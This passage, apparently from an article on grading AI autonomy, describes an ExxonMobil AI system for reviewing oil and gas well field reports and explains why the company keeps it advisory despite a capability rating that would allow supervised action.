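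A second ExxonMobil system shows why the later steps matter. It helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year on oil and gas wells, and it can answer questions, analyse drawings and calculate equipment sizes. Zheng and colleagues rate it C3, which would permit it to act under supervision at A3, but the company only lets it give advice. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. With better automatic checks for some of the reversible tasks, the company could let the system carry those out under supervision, even if the system had become no more capable.
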